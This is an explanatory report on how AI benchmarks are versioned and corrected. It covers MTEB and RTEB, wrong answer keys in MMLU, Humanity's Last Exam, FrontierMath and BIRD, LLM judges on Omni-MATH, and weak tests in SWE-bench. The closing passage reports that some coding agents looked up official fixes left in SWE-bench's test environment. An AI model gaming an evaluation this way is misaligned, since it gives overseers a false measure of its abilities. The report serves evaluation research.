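
| Model checkpoint | Task | Dataset revision | Package | Score |
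|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, a1 | ShopReviews | 7c | 1.38.4 | 62.0% |
| Egret, d3 | ShopReviews | 7c | 1.38.4 | 61.0% |
| Heron, a1 | ShopReviews.v2 | 9f | 1.39.0 | 58.9% |
| Egret, d3 | ShopReviews.v2 | 9f | 1.39.0 | 61.1% |

Egret now leads, and each of the four scores is correct for its task. The last two rows exist only because someone reran both models on the new task. If nobody had rerun Egret, the new task would list only Heron.

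### A real correction in May 2025

The contributor AlexeyVatolin (2025) proposed cleaning several sets of product reviews, tweets and other short texts. He had changed the existing tasks directly, and a reviewer asked him to create second versions instead so that existing results would not change. The final correction covered nine Arabic and Bengali tasks.

Some of the faults were serious. One task, a set of 1,800 Jordanian tweets, had no separate test data, so the benchmark trained and tested on the same tweets. The clean-up removed 161 of the 2,110 test tweets from another task, on sarcasm, including 130 that also appeared in the training data.

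AlexeyVatolin ran two small models before and after the correction and revised his cleaning method twice in response to reviewers. The table shows three of the tasks.

| Task | Model | Original score | First cleaning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online store reviews | multilingual-e5-small | 36.2% | 31.2% | 36.6% |
| Online store reviews | MiniLM-L12-v2 | 32.2% | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| Restaurant reviews | multilingual-e5-small | 63.6% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
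| Restaurant reviews | MiniLM-L12-v2 | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.3% |
| Sarcastic tweets | multilingual-e5-small | 60.9% | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| Sarcastic tweets | MiniLM-L12-v2 | 54.1% | 46.8% | 54.1% |

On restaurant reviews, MiniLM took the lead after the first cleaning and lost it again in the final version. Both cleaned datasets were defensible, and they differed in details such as whether to drop very short reviews. Some of the movement is also chance, because each test trains a simple classifier on the model's output using only eight examples per category, and splitting the data differently changes which examples it gets. In the final version, multilingual-e5-small was ahead of MiniLM on all nine tasks, as it had been before the correction. This comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't show how the ranking as a whole changed.

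MTEB's task list now includes both the old and new tasks. According to MTEB's guide *Adding a Dataset*, a corrected task also names its predecessor, and the guide's example links to the discussion in which contributors made the change. The maintainers had come to insist on an explanation, and one of them, Kenneth Enevoldsen, wrote during the review that the reasons for earlier version changes had not been clear.

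### Checks on a new submission

Under MTEB's *Submit Results*, developers still test their models themselves, using the MTEB package, and then propose adding the result files to the public collection. The maintainers aim to review each proposal in less than a week, and may ask about suspicious scores or request a check for leaked test data. MTEB no longer counts scores on a model's own page, citing the need for high-quality metadata.

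The developer also has to describe the model using the fields listed in MTEB's *Adding a Model*, which include the exact revision, release date, size, licence, maximum text length and training datasets. The model must be publicly available as a download or an online service. If it comes with a paper, the developer has to reproduce the paper's results on at least one benchmark.

Automated checks look for missing fields and test whether the model loads. The package's own tests use miniature tasks of two or three examples and dummy models that return random numbers, so they find broken software quickly and with little computation. A separate check screens new datasets for duplicates, very short texts and too few examples. Contributors also run two standard models on each new dataset to check that the task is neither trivial nor impossible.

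These automated checks can't establish whether a submitted score is correct. *Maintaining MTEB* calls the collection "verified", but people verify it only by reading submissions and asking questions. Anyone who doubts an open model's score can repeat the run with the recorded versions. For a model behind an online service, *Maintaining MTEB* acknowledges that everyone has to trust the company to keep serving the same version. The review also can't detect selective reporting of the kind seen on Chatbot Arena, because most of the test data is public and developers can test variants privately without the maintainers knowing how many they tried.

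### Upkeep and missing scores

The numbering helps only if the maintainers follow their own rules, and at first they often didn't. While rebuilding the package for more languages, they sometimes released changes that broke users' code under version numbers meant for additions or small fixes. Model developers complained, and *Maintaining MTEB* acknowledges the problem. In a discussion of a change by x-tabdeveloping, Enevoldsen told a critic that the tests for text-only models should be stable after version 2.0.0.

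That version came out in October 2025. MTEB (2025) explained that years of contributions had left the package bloated and hard to maintain, and that only a large rebuild would allow new features without constant breakage. The old way of starting an evaluation still worked but produced a warning. People with their own model code had to adapt it.

The package has kept changing quickly. *mteb 2.27.22* (Enevoldsen, Tazi and Reimers, 2026) dates that version to 23 November 2026 and lists three current maintainers. By 1 December MTEB had reached 2.27.33. Most patches probably don't affect scores, but a bug fix can change one, and the maintainers don't re-run every model after each release. Readers can use the recorded version to find out which scores came before a fix, but not what those scores would be now.

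Version 2 can download the public collection of results and run only the missing tests, which saves a great deal of computing but leaves older scores unchanged. A corrected task starts with no scores, so someone has to run each model on it, which is impossible for closed models that their companies have withdrawn.

After a redesign of the leaderboard, the user people-search-assistant complained in *Why is MTEB unusable after UI upgrade?* that the page no longer showed voyage-3-m-exp as the best model for retrieval. The maintainers replied that sorting worked but the model's scores were missing.

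Smaller tests reduce the compute needed to re-evaluate models. *MMTEB* (2025) introduced an English benchmark that needs only 2% of the original documents and ranks models in a similar order. Version 2 also has an option to save a model's individual predictions, which would let maintainers re-grade some tasks after a correction to the answer key.

### Training on the benchmark's own tasks

Many MTEB datasets have a training portion and a test portion. A model trained only on the training portion hasn't seen the test questions, so this isn't contamination in the strict sense. But the two portions are very similar, so the model's score may be a poor measure of how well it handles other texts. On the older English benchmark, the highest-ranking models had been trained on the benchmark's tasks.

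The leaderboard measures this overlap with a "zero-shot score":

*z* = 1 − *n*(train) / *n*(total),

where *n*(total) is the number of datasets in the benchmark and *n*(train) is the number that the model was trained on. A model trained on 2 of 40 datasets gets 95%. The real model e5-mistral-7b-instruct also has 95% on the second version of the English benchmark, and it performs well across the board.

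The maintainers first used this score as a filter. The leaderboard showed only models that scored 100% and models whose training data was unknown, so developers who admitted to using even one benchmark dataset had their models hidden and could have avoided this by disclosing nothing. Users objected that the filter punished honesty, and the maintainers replaced it with a more detailed display that shows the overlap as context.

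The score still depends on what developers declare, because the maintainers can't inspect the training data of most models. It is also coarse, since a dataset counts in full whether the model saw ten examples or all of them, while data that closely imitates it doesn't count at all. Octen, a developer of embedding models, describes generating millions of training pairs for the four specialist fields and 20 languages of MTEB's newer retrieval benchmark. Such pairs can be legitimate and useful training data, but the formula doesn't account for them.

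### Private datasets for retrieval

That newer benchmark is the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB), which tests how well models find documents in law, finance, healthcare and computer code. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced a trial version on 1 October 2025 with 20 open datasets that anyone can run and 13 private ones that only the maintainers can run. The maintainers publish a description, statistics and a few samples of each private dataset. A model that does much worse on the private data has probably overfitted to the open data.

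As stephantul points out in *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, this stops developers from testing endless variants on their own. But it also means that keeping the leaderboard up to date takes the maintainers substantial effort. Several of the private datasets also come from public sources named in the announcement, such as a Japanese government website of laws and the financial question set TAT-QA, so a model may have trained on the same text without its developer ever seeing the private version.

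A more damaging problem was that the maintainers could see the data. They had promised not to publish models trained on it, but some had ties to companies that compete on the leaderboard. One person who co-wrote the announcement lists membership of both the RTEB group and Voyage AI, which sells embedding models, on their Hugging Face profile. Octen complained publicly that only some participants had access to the private datasets. Octen says core members of the MTEB team acknowledged the structural advantage. None of this shows that anyone trained on the data.

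Octen also used statistical evidence to argue that some models led mainly because of the private datasets. Its own results table, from early 2026, gives only weak grounds for suspicion. Scores are out of 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Model | Open datasets | Private datasets | All datasets | Private minus open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.53 | 81.57 | 80.45 | 2.04 |
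| voyage-3-large | 74.34 | 82.77 | 78.12 | 8.43 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 72.18 | 80.75 | 76.02 | 8.57 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.10 | 78.38 | 75.47 | 5.28 |
| Cohere-embed-v4.0 | 65.34 | 79.43 | 71.66 | 14.09 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 50.90 | 70.91 | 59.87 | 20.01 |

Every model in Octen's table with both scores did better on the private datasets than on the open ones, so the private datasets were probably easier. Voyage's model gained more than Octen's, but Google's and Cohere's gained at least as much as Voyage's. Octen's small gain could equally mean that its training suited the open datasets unusually well. Octen also had an interest in the outcome, because its lead over voyage-3-large grows from 2.33 points to 5.19 without the private scores.

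The maintainers removed the private scores from the summary table and stopped using them to calculate ranks. At the end of November 2026, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page still described the removal as temporary. In the code for the correction, MTEB also deleted the old average over all datasets and gave its name, "Mean (Task)", to the average over the open datasets. The note on the page mentions the missing column and links to an announcement, but it doesn't mention the change to the average. The benchmark kept the name "RTEB(beta)", with no new version number. By Octen's figures, the change would lower voyage-3-large's "Mean (Task)" score from 78.12 to 74.34.

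## 2024 to 2026: question sets with wrong answers

Versioning records which version of a dataset produced a score, but not whether the dataset's answers are right. Between 2024 and 2026, auditors checked several prominent question sets and found faults in 6% to more than 60% of the questions, depending on the set. Correcting Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath raised scores but barely changed the models' ranking, while correcting a third set, a test of database queries, changed most models' ranks.

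### What a wrong key does to a ranking

A wrong answer key puts a ceiling on scores. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Weaker models lose fewer points, because they would have got many of those questions wrong anyway, so key errors matter more as models improve. (Faulty software tests do the same to programming benchmarks.)

A wrong key can also reward memory. A model that has seen the test's answers in training may repeat the wrong ones and earn marks that a better model misses. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the model's accuracy on the other questions, and *m* the share of faulty questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Then

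published score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*.

If two models repeat the same share of the wrong answers, the errors shrink the gap between them but keep their order. If 10% of the questions have wrong answers in the key, a model that repeats 80% of those answers gains 8 points over a model that repeats none, which is enough to hide the second model's lead of almost 9 points on the sound questions.

The table shows three invented models on a 100-question test whose answer key is wrong for 10 questions. Model R has memorised much of the key.

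| Model | Right on the 90 sound questions | Right on the 10 faulty questions | Same wrong answer as the key | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 9 | 0 | 80% | 89% |
| Q | 78 | 8 | 1 | 79% | 86% |
| R | 76 | 1 | 8 | 84% | 77% |

The correction raises P and Q by similar amounts and moves R from first to last. If R had answered the faulty questions as P did, it would have scored 76% before the correction and 85% after it, and the order would have stayed the same.

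### MMLU-Redux

MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Hugging Face's leaderboard had used since 2023, was one of the first large language-model benchmarks to be checked systematically for errors. In June 2024 Gema and colleagues published *Are We Done with MMLU?*, for which annotators re-examined 100 questions from each of 30 subjects. They later extended the sample to all 57 subjects, or 5,700 questions. The annotators recorded whether a question or its options were unclear, whether no option or more than one was correct, and whether the answer key was wrong.

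Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The worst subject was virology, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions. Virology supplies only 166 of the test's 14,042 questions, so it has little influence on the overall score, but anyone who used MMLU to compare models on virology was relying on a largely faulty test. Accounting for the errors changed the ranking of models in some of the subjects with many errors.

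A model can still be marked correct on an unclear question, so the highest achievable score on MMLU was probably somewhat above 93.5%. By mid-2024 the best models scored in the high 80s and were often less than a point apart, so even a small share of faulty questions mattered.

Gema and colleagues released their corrections to the answer key as a separate dataset, MMLU-Redux, and some developers began to report scores on it. The original test remained in use with its errors.

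### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of questions written by specialists in many academic fields. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released it in early 2025, when the best models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. To make the test hard, the maintainers accepted only questions that leading models had failed.

This filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them have a wrong key, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and hardly any faulty ones. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% (50 out of 240).

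The maintainers of *Humanity's Last Exam* made a first round of corrections soon after its release. In an update on Scale AI's leaderboard dated 3 April 2025, they set the exam's size at 2,500 questions after removing errors that readers had reported through a bug bounty and questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. The old table stayed online as "HLE-preview", and the maintainers noted that models scored about the same on both versions.

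In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article attributes the errors partly to the original review, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

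The maintainers' own checks found lower error rates. A later revision of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) put the rate at 15.4% for the whole test and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. With only one reviewer per question, the figure was 25%. Much of the difference between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to agree before a question counts as wrong. Even the lowest estimate is larger than the difference in score between many neighbouring models.

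The maintainers also planned a version that they could keep correcting. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, they have since launched it as HLE-Rolling and update it in response to readers' reports. Because the test changes, a score on it means little without the date.

In February 2026 a team at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, published a much larger revision. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions in three steps:

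1. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several AI models attempted it eight times. Alibaba's own experts weighed this evidence and kept 668 questions unchanged.
2. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable. AI models suggested further repairs, and Alibaba's experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions.
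3. The team labelled the other 689 "uncertain" and recorded what kind of specialist could settle each one.

Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but the effect on scores was smaller than this suggests because many of the faults were in the worked solutions, which graders normally ignore.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions, with five runs per question. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer the team had revised.

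| Model | Full set, original | Full set, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
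| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points on the full set, and the ranking stayed the same except that the correction broke a tie. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. The gains imply that these questions make up about a quarter of the set. That is more than the maintainers' figure of 15.4%, though Zhai and colleagues also counted problems with notation and wording.

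HLE also asks models how confident they are, and wrong answer keys had distorted the resulting calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, because many of the confident answers originally marked wrong had been correct.

The corrected scores need some caution. AI models helped find the errors and suggest the repairs, so the new key may favour answers that current models tend to give. The results also show signs of carelessness. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical original scores on both sets, and some gains given in the text differ from the table by up to about one point.

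Some corrections are matters of judgement. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. It asks what share of the tokens the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than all of them, because chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is exactly all, which is correct in theory, though an engineer who has run the algorithm could still defend the original.

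### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. Its first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of them private. A model submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

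Keeping FrontierMath's problems secret protects them from contamination, but it also prevents most outsiders from finding errors and makes it important who has access. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

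In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch AI should have been more open with its contributors. He said the contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI was preparing a held-out set whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

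Epoch AI now discloses near the top of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* results page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Our World in Data also discloses the funding in the notes to its chart of FrontierMath scores.

The first hint of a ceiling came in late 2025, when Epoch AI examined how many of the problems current models could solve. It ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times, and the share solved at least once levelled off below 50%. Including all its recorded runs of other models raised the share to 57%. Epoch AI guessed that the share would not pass 70% however many times these models were run.

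On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. This suggested another reason for the ceiling, because if a third of the problems were impossible to score on, no model could have got much above 67%. This figure's match with the earlier guess may be partly a coincidence, because the models of 2025 also failed many sound problems.

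Epoch AI published the warning before it had corrected scores and promised to release them after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The table follows the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page.

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

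The 147 problems that were corrected or removed make up 42% of the original set. The review in May had counted only fatal errors, which may be why its figure was lower. If no model could have earned a point on any of the 147, the highest possible score on version 1 would have been 57% in Tiers 1–3 and 62% in Tier 4. The real maximum was probably higher, since a model can sometimes earn the point despite a minor error.

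Epoch AI ran notable models on version 2 of FrontierMath, starting with recent Claude Opus models. Every model's score rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to the Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI had access to part of the benchmark, but its GPT-5.5 scored lower on Tier 4, at about 75%.

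These figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which also compares Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. The date suggests that the Opus 4.5 score is from version 1, which readers could easily miss. If so, Opus 4.5 had solved at most four of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 repaired problems after the correction, it would have solved 16 of the 41 that remain private, or 39%. Most of the rise to 88% must therefore come from a better model, but the correction could account for as much as 30 points.

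Epoch AI kept version 1 online and links to it from the changelog, so readers can still look up old scores and the earlier state of the problems. They can't check the corrections, because nearly all the problems are still private.

In September 2026 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a test that needs no answer key. The test, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, has 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A question can still be faulty if its Lean statement differs from the problem mathematicians had in mind. Contamination will return as people publish solutions, so Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all the models on the rest.

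### A correction that reordered the table

Text-to-SQL systems turn questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the language most databases use. BIRD, a popular benchmark for these systems, had 100 methods on its leaderboard in October 2025. Its grader runs the system's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results, so a wrong reference query acts like a wrong answer key.

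Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited a 498-question subset of BIRD. They built an AI reviewer that ran trial queries on each database and wrote a report on every question, at an average cost of $0.44 per question. It flagged 274 questions, and human experts confirmed 228 of the flags. An earlier audit and a further manual search brought the total to 263 questions with errors, or 52.8% of the subset. Jin and Zhu also found errors in 76 of the 121 questions (62.8%) that had public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark.

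The errors fall into four groups, and one question can have several.

- *The query doesn't match the question.* One question asks about the weather near a given point, and the reference query swaps the point's latitude and longitude.
- *The query misreads the database.* Some questions about a club event's budget need the sum of several rows, and the reference query doesn't add them up.
- *The annotator got a fact wrong.* A question about pupils in grades 1 to 12 uses enrolment figures for "K-12", which include kindergarten.
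- *The question is ambiguous.* One question asks for a doctor's diagnosis, and two tables in the database have a column with that name.

An ambiguous question can still have a usable reference query, so these error rates don't directly measure how many marks systems lost. To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They then used both versions to test all 16 leaderboard systems that had working public code.

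| System | Rank before | Rank after | Relative change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 | fell |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 | fell |
| GSR | 4 | 13 | +3% |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) | +27% |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) | +31% |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 | +29% |

CHESS rose from 62 correct answers to 81. The average system moved five places. Jin and Zhu also calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the original sample and the full development set was 0.85, so the sample represented the leaderboard well. The correlation between the original and corrected samples was 0.32, which is not significantly different from zero with only 16 systems.

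Three questions show how a correction can change the ranking. Jin and Zhu repaired only the reference queries for questions 1200, 1286 and 1302, and CHESS went from wrong to right on all three, while a fine-tuned model called SFT CodeS-15B went from right to wrong. In two of the questions, the annotators had left the keyword DISTINCT out of a count, so their query could count the same patient several times. CodeS had made the same mistake and was marked right, while CHESS was marked wrong for a correct query.

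CodeS could have done this without seeing the test. BIRD also has a training set, and a system trained on it may learn its annotators' habits, including the bad ones. In the earlier formula, *m* varied a good deal among the text-to-SQL systems, and *e* was close to a half. On HLE and FrontierMath, the leading models lost marks for more similar reasons, and fewer questions were faulty.

Some of the movement is chance, because each score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The experiment also used only one sample of the development set. The result depends, too, on how much the auditors correct. When they repaired only the queries and left faulty questions unchanged, the resulting order had a correlation of just 0.59 with the order after full correction.

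The maintainers of Spider 2.0 updated their reference queries on 29 October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy. BIRD's maintainers keep a separate test set hidden, so outsiders can't audit it in the same way. Jin and Zhu published their corrected BIRD questions.

### Wrong data or a wrong judge

Many benchmarks with free-form answers now use a second language model to judge whether an answer matches the key. The judge can make mistakes even when the key is correct, so a low score can be due to the tested model, the data or the judge.

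Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, separated the last two on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 problems from mathematics competitions. A mathematician reviewed every problem statement twice and edited 647 of them, for example to restore missing information. The mathematician also tagged 247 problems that an automatic judge could not grade against a short final answer, including 115 that asked for a proof and 61 that had originally come with an image. The other 4,181 problems form a clean subset called Omni-MATH-2-Filtered.

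Five models each answered the clean problems, and two judges graded the same answers. One was Omni-Judge, a small model that the Omni-MATH team trained to grade answers, and the other was GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI.

| Model | Score by Omni-Judge | Rank | Score by GPT-5 mini | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 1 | 86.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 2 | 84.5% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 3 | 89.9% | 1 |
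| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 4 | 83.0% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 5 | 79.3% | 5 |

Since the problems and answers were identical, changing the judge was enough to move Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. OpenAI's judge did not obviously favour OpenAI's model, which gained one point while Gemini gained 6.5. For every model, the judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems.

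Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers to find out which judge was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 86 of them and GPT-5 mini in 12. After excluding cases caused by errors in the data, Ballon and colleagues attribute 96.4% of the mistakes to Omni-Judge. It usually erred by treating equal expressions as different, much as Hugging Face's old mathematics grader had. In one case, it rejected the model's answer of (3 + √93)/6, which equals the key's 1/2 + √93/6.

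A better judge model can't make up for a wrong answer key, and it may apply the key more strictly. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, the largest of which is (3, 1). But (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85, and GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of solutions. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge and instructed to trust the key, marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, but for a mistaken reason.

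Both judges did poorly on the problems that the mathematician had tagged. On 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to solve them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. In another problem, contestants had to estimate how many numbers up to a million have a certain property. GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 of 25 points under the contest's rule, but Omni-Judge gave it no credit because it was not the exact number.

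The clean subset still has wrong reference answers. Ballon and colleagues revised the problem statements but did not systematically check the answers. In the 100 disagreements between judges that they examined, they found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and three badly posed problems. Such errors are more likely to turn up where judges disagree, so the rate in the whole set is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

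## 2023 to February 2026: SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks use software tests instead of an answer key. The best known is SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2023. Outsiders later found that some of its tests accepted wrong fixes and others rejected correct ones. Agents could also look up some of the solutions while being evaluated, a problem that came to light in 2025. The maintainers closed that loophole and introduced a common setup for comparing models, but they kept all 500 tasks of their main leaderboard.

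### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Users report a problem by opening an issue. A developer can propose a fix as a pull request, which the project's team can merge into the code. The researchers collected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. One of these pull requests comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break, and the fix changed the pattern it uses to check usernames.

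The benchmark handles each task in five steps:

1. The harness restores the project's code to its state before the fix.
2. The agent receives this code and the text of the issue. It does not see the official fix or the tests.
3. The agent edits the code, and the harness saves the edits as a patch, a file that lists every changed line.
4. The harness applies the patch to the old code and runs two groups of tests.
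5. A small program called a parser reads the test log. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passed.

Tests in the first group, "fail-to-pass", fail on the old code and pass with the official fix. For the Django task, such a test would enter a name with a line break at the end and check that Django rejects it. Tests in the second group, "pass-to-pass", pass both before and after the fix and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. There is no partial credit. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks, and in March 2024 the maintainers added Lite, a selection of 300 that is cheaper to run.

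Most of the fail-to-pass tests were written to confirm one particular fix. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the tests were not meant to accept every fix that works. The tests can therefore reject a correct patch that takes a different approach, and they can also accept an incorrect patch because the original developers only had to check their own solution.

### The cut to 500 tasks

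OpenAI found that the first version underrated models. Some tests were too specific, some issues were too vague to show what the tests would require, and some tests could fail because of the operating system or the Python version. In 2024 OpenAI and the maintainers had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Each task had three independent reviewers. 500 tasks, or 29%, passed, and OpenAI released them that August as SWE-bench Verified.

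The reviewers also estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI by Brand and Denain (2025). Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. Some technical problems remained, and Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

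Developers soon quoted scores on Verified in most major model releases. Martinez and Franch (2026) report in *What's in a Benchmark?* that by 18 September 2025 the leaderboard had 133 entries and a top score of 76.8%. The top score had risen by more than 20 percentage points in a year.

### UTBoost

The 2024 review focused on tasks that were unfair to models. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead looked for tests so weak that wrong patches passed.

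One of their examples concerns seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make its curve-fitting function handle missing data. In the original test, every point with a missing value lacked both *x* and *y*. A patch from an IBM agent passed this test by dropping missing values from the *x* and *y* lists separately. But if a point lacked only its *x* value, the lists ended up with different lengths and the program stopped with an error.

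UTBoost searches for such gaps as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the project. It picks the three files where new tests are most likely to belong, then the functions, then the lines.
2. It writes new tests, in 61 attempts per task at varying temperatures.
3. The new tests run on the official fix and on every agent's patch that had passed the old tests.
4. If a patch behaves differently from the official fix, two of the researchers examine the case by hand and decide whether the old tests were inadequate.

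This cost an average of $1.60 per task in model fees. For seaborn, UTBoost produced a test in which only *x* has a missing value, and the IBM patch failed it.

The researchers also found a fault in the parser. Some Django tests print a description on a second line of the log, and the parser recorded that description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test and missed the real one. More than half of the tasks had such errors in their lists of tests, though most did not change a verdict. On Verified, correcting the parser exposed 79 wrong patches and the new tests exposed 92, with a small overlap.

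| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with tests that were too weak | 23 | 26 |
| Tasks with errors in the list of tests | 164 | 271 |
| Wrong patches that had passed | 176 | 169 |
| Entries re-graded | 44 | 45 |
| Entries whose rank changed | 18 (40.9%) | 11 (24.4%) |

Most changes in rank were small. Among the top 16 on Lite, scores fell by 0.7 to 2.7 points, and the only changes in rank were three swaps between neighbours. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of another agent, devlo, with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost credit for seven tasks and devlo for three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

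UTBoost only works on tasks that at least one agent has already solved, which was 82% of Verified at the time. It also missed many weak tests. The paper *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. These tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 14.56 points, compared with 0.70 for UTBoost's. All of the top 30 entries changed rank, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82. The new tests for 53 tasks were faulty at first, and the *SWE-ABS* team had to repair them.

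The official leaderboard does not seem to have adopted any of these corrections. Yu and colleagues calculated their "updated leaderboards" themselves from the saved patches. When Martinez and Franch examined the official site in September 2025, two months after UTBoost appeared at a major conference, they found no check on correctness beyond the existing tests and no explicit versioning of the benchmark.

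Even perfect tests would not measure everything a software project wants from a patch. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects to review patches from five models without knowing who had written each one. The developers accepted 68% of the official fixes. After METR adjusted for that rate, they would have merged about half of the models' patches that passed the tests. They rejected many patches for poor code quality, which SWE-bench doesn't claim to grade, but rejected others because they failed to solve the problem or broke something else.

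### The 2025 leak

In September 2025, users discovered that the test environment still contained later versions of some projects' code, where agents could find the official fix. Some agents had done so, a form of contamination that occurs during testing.

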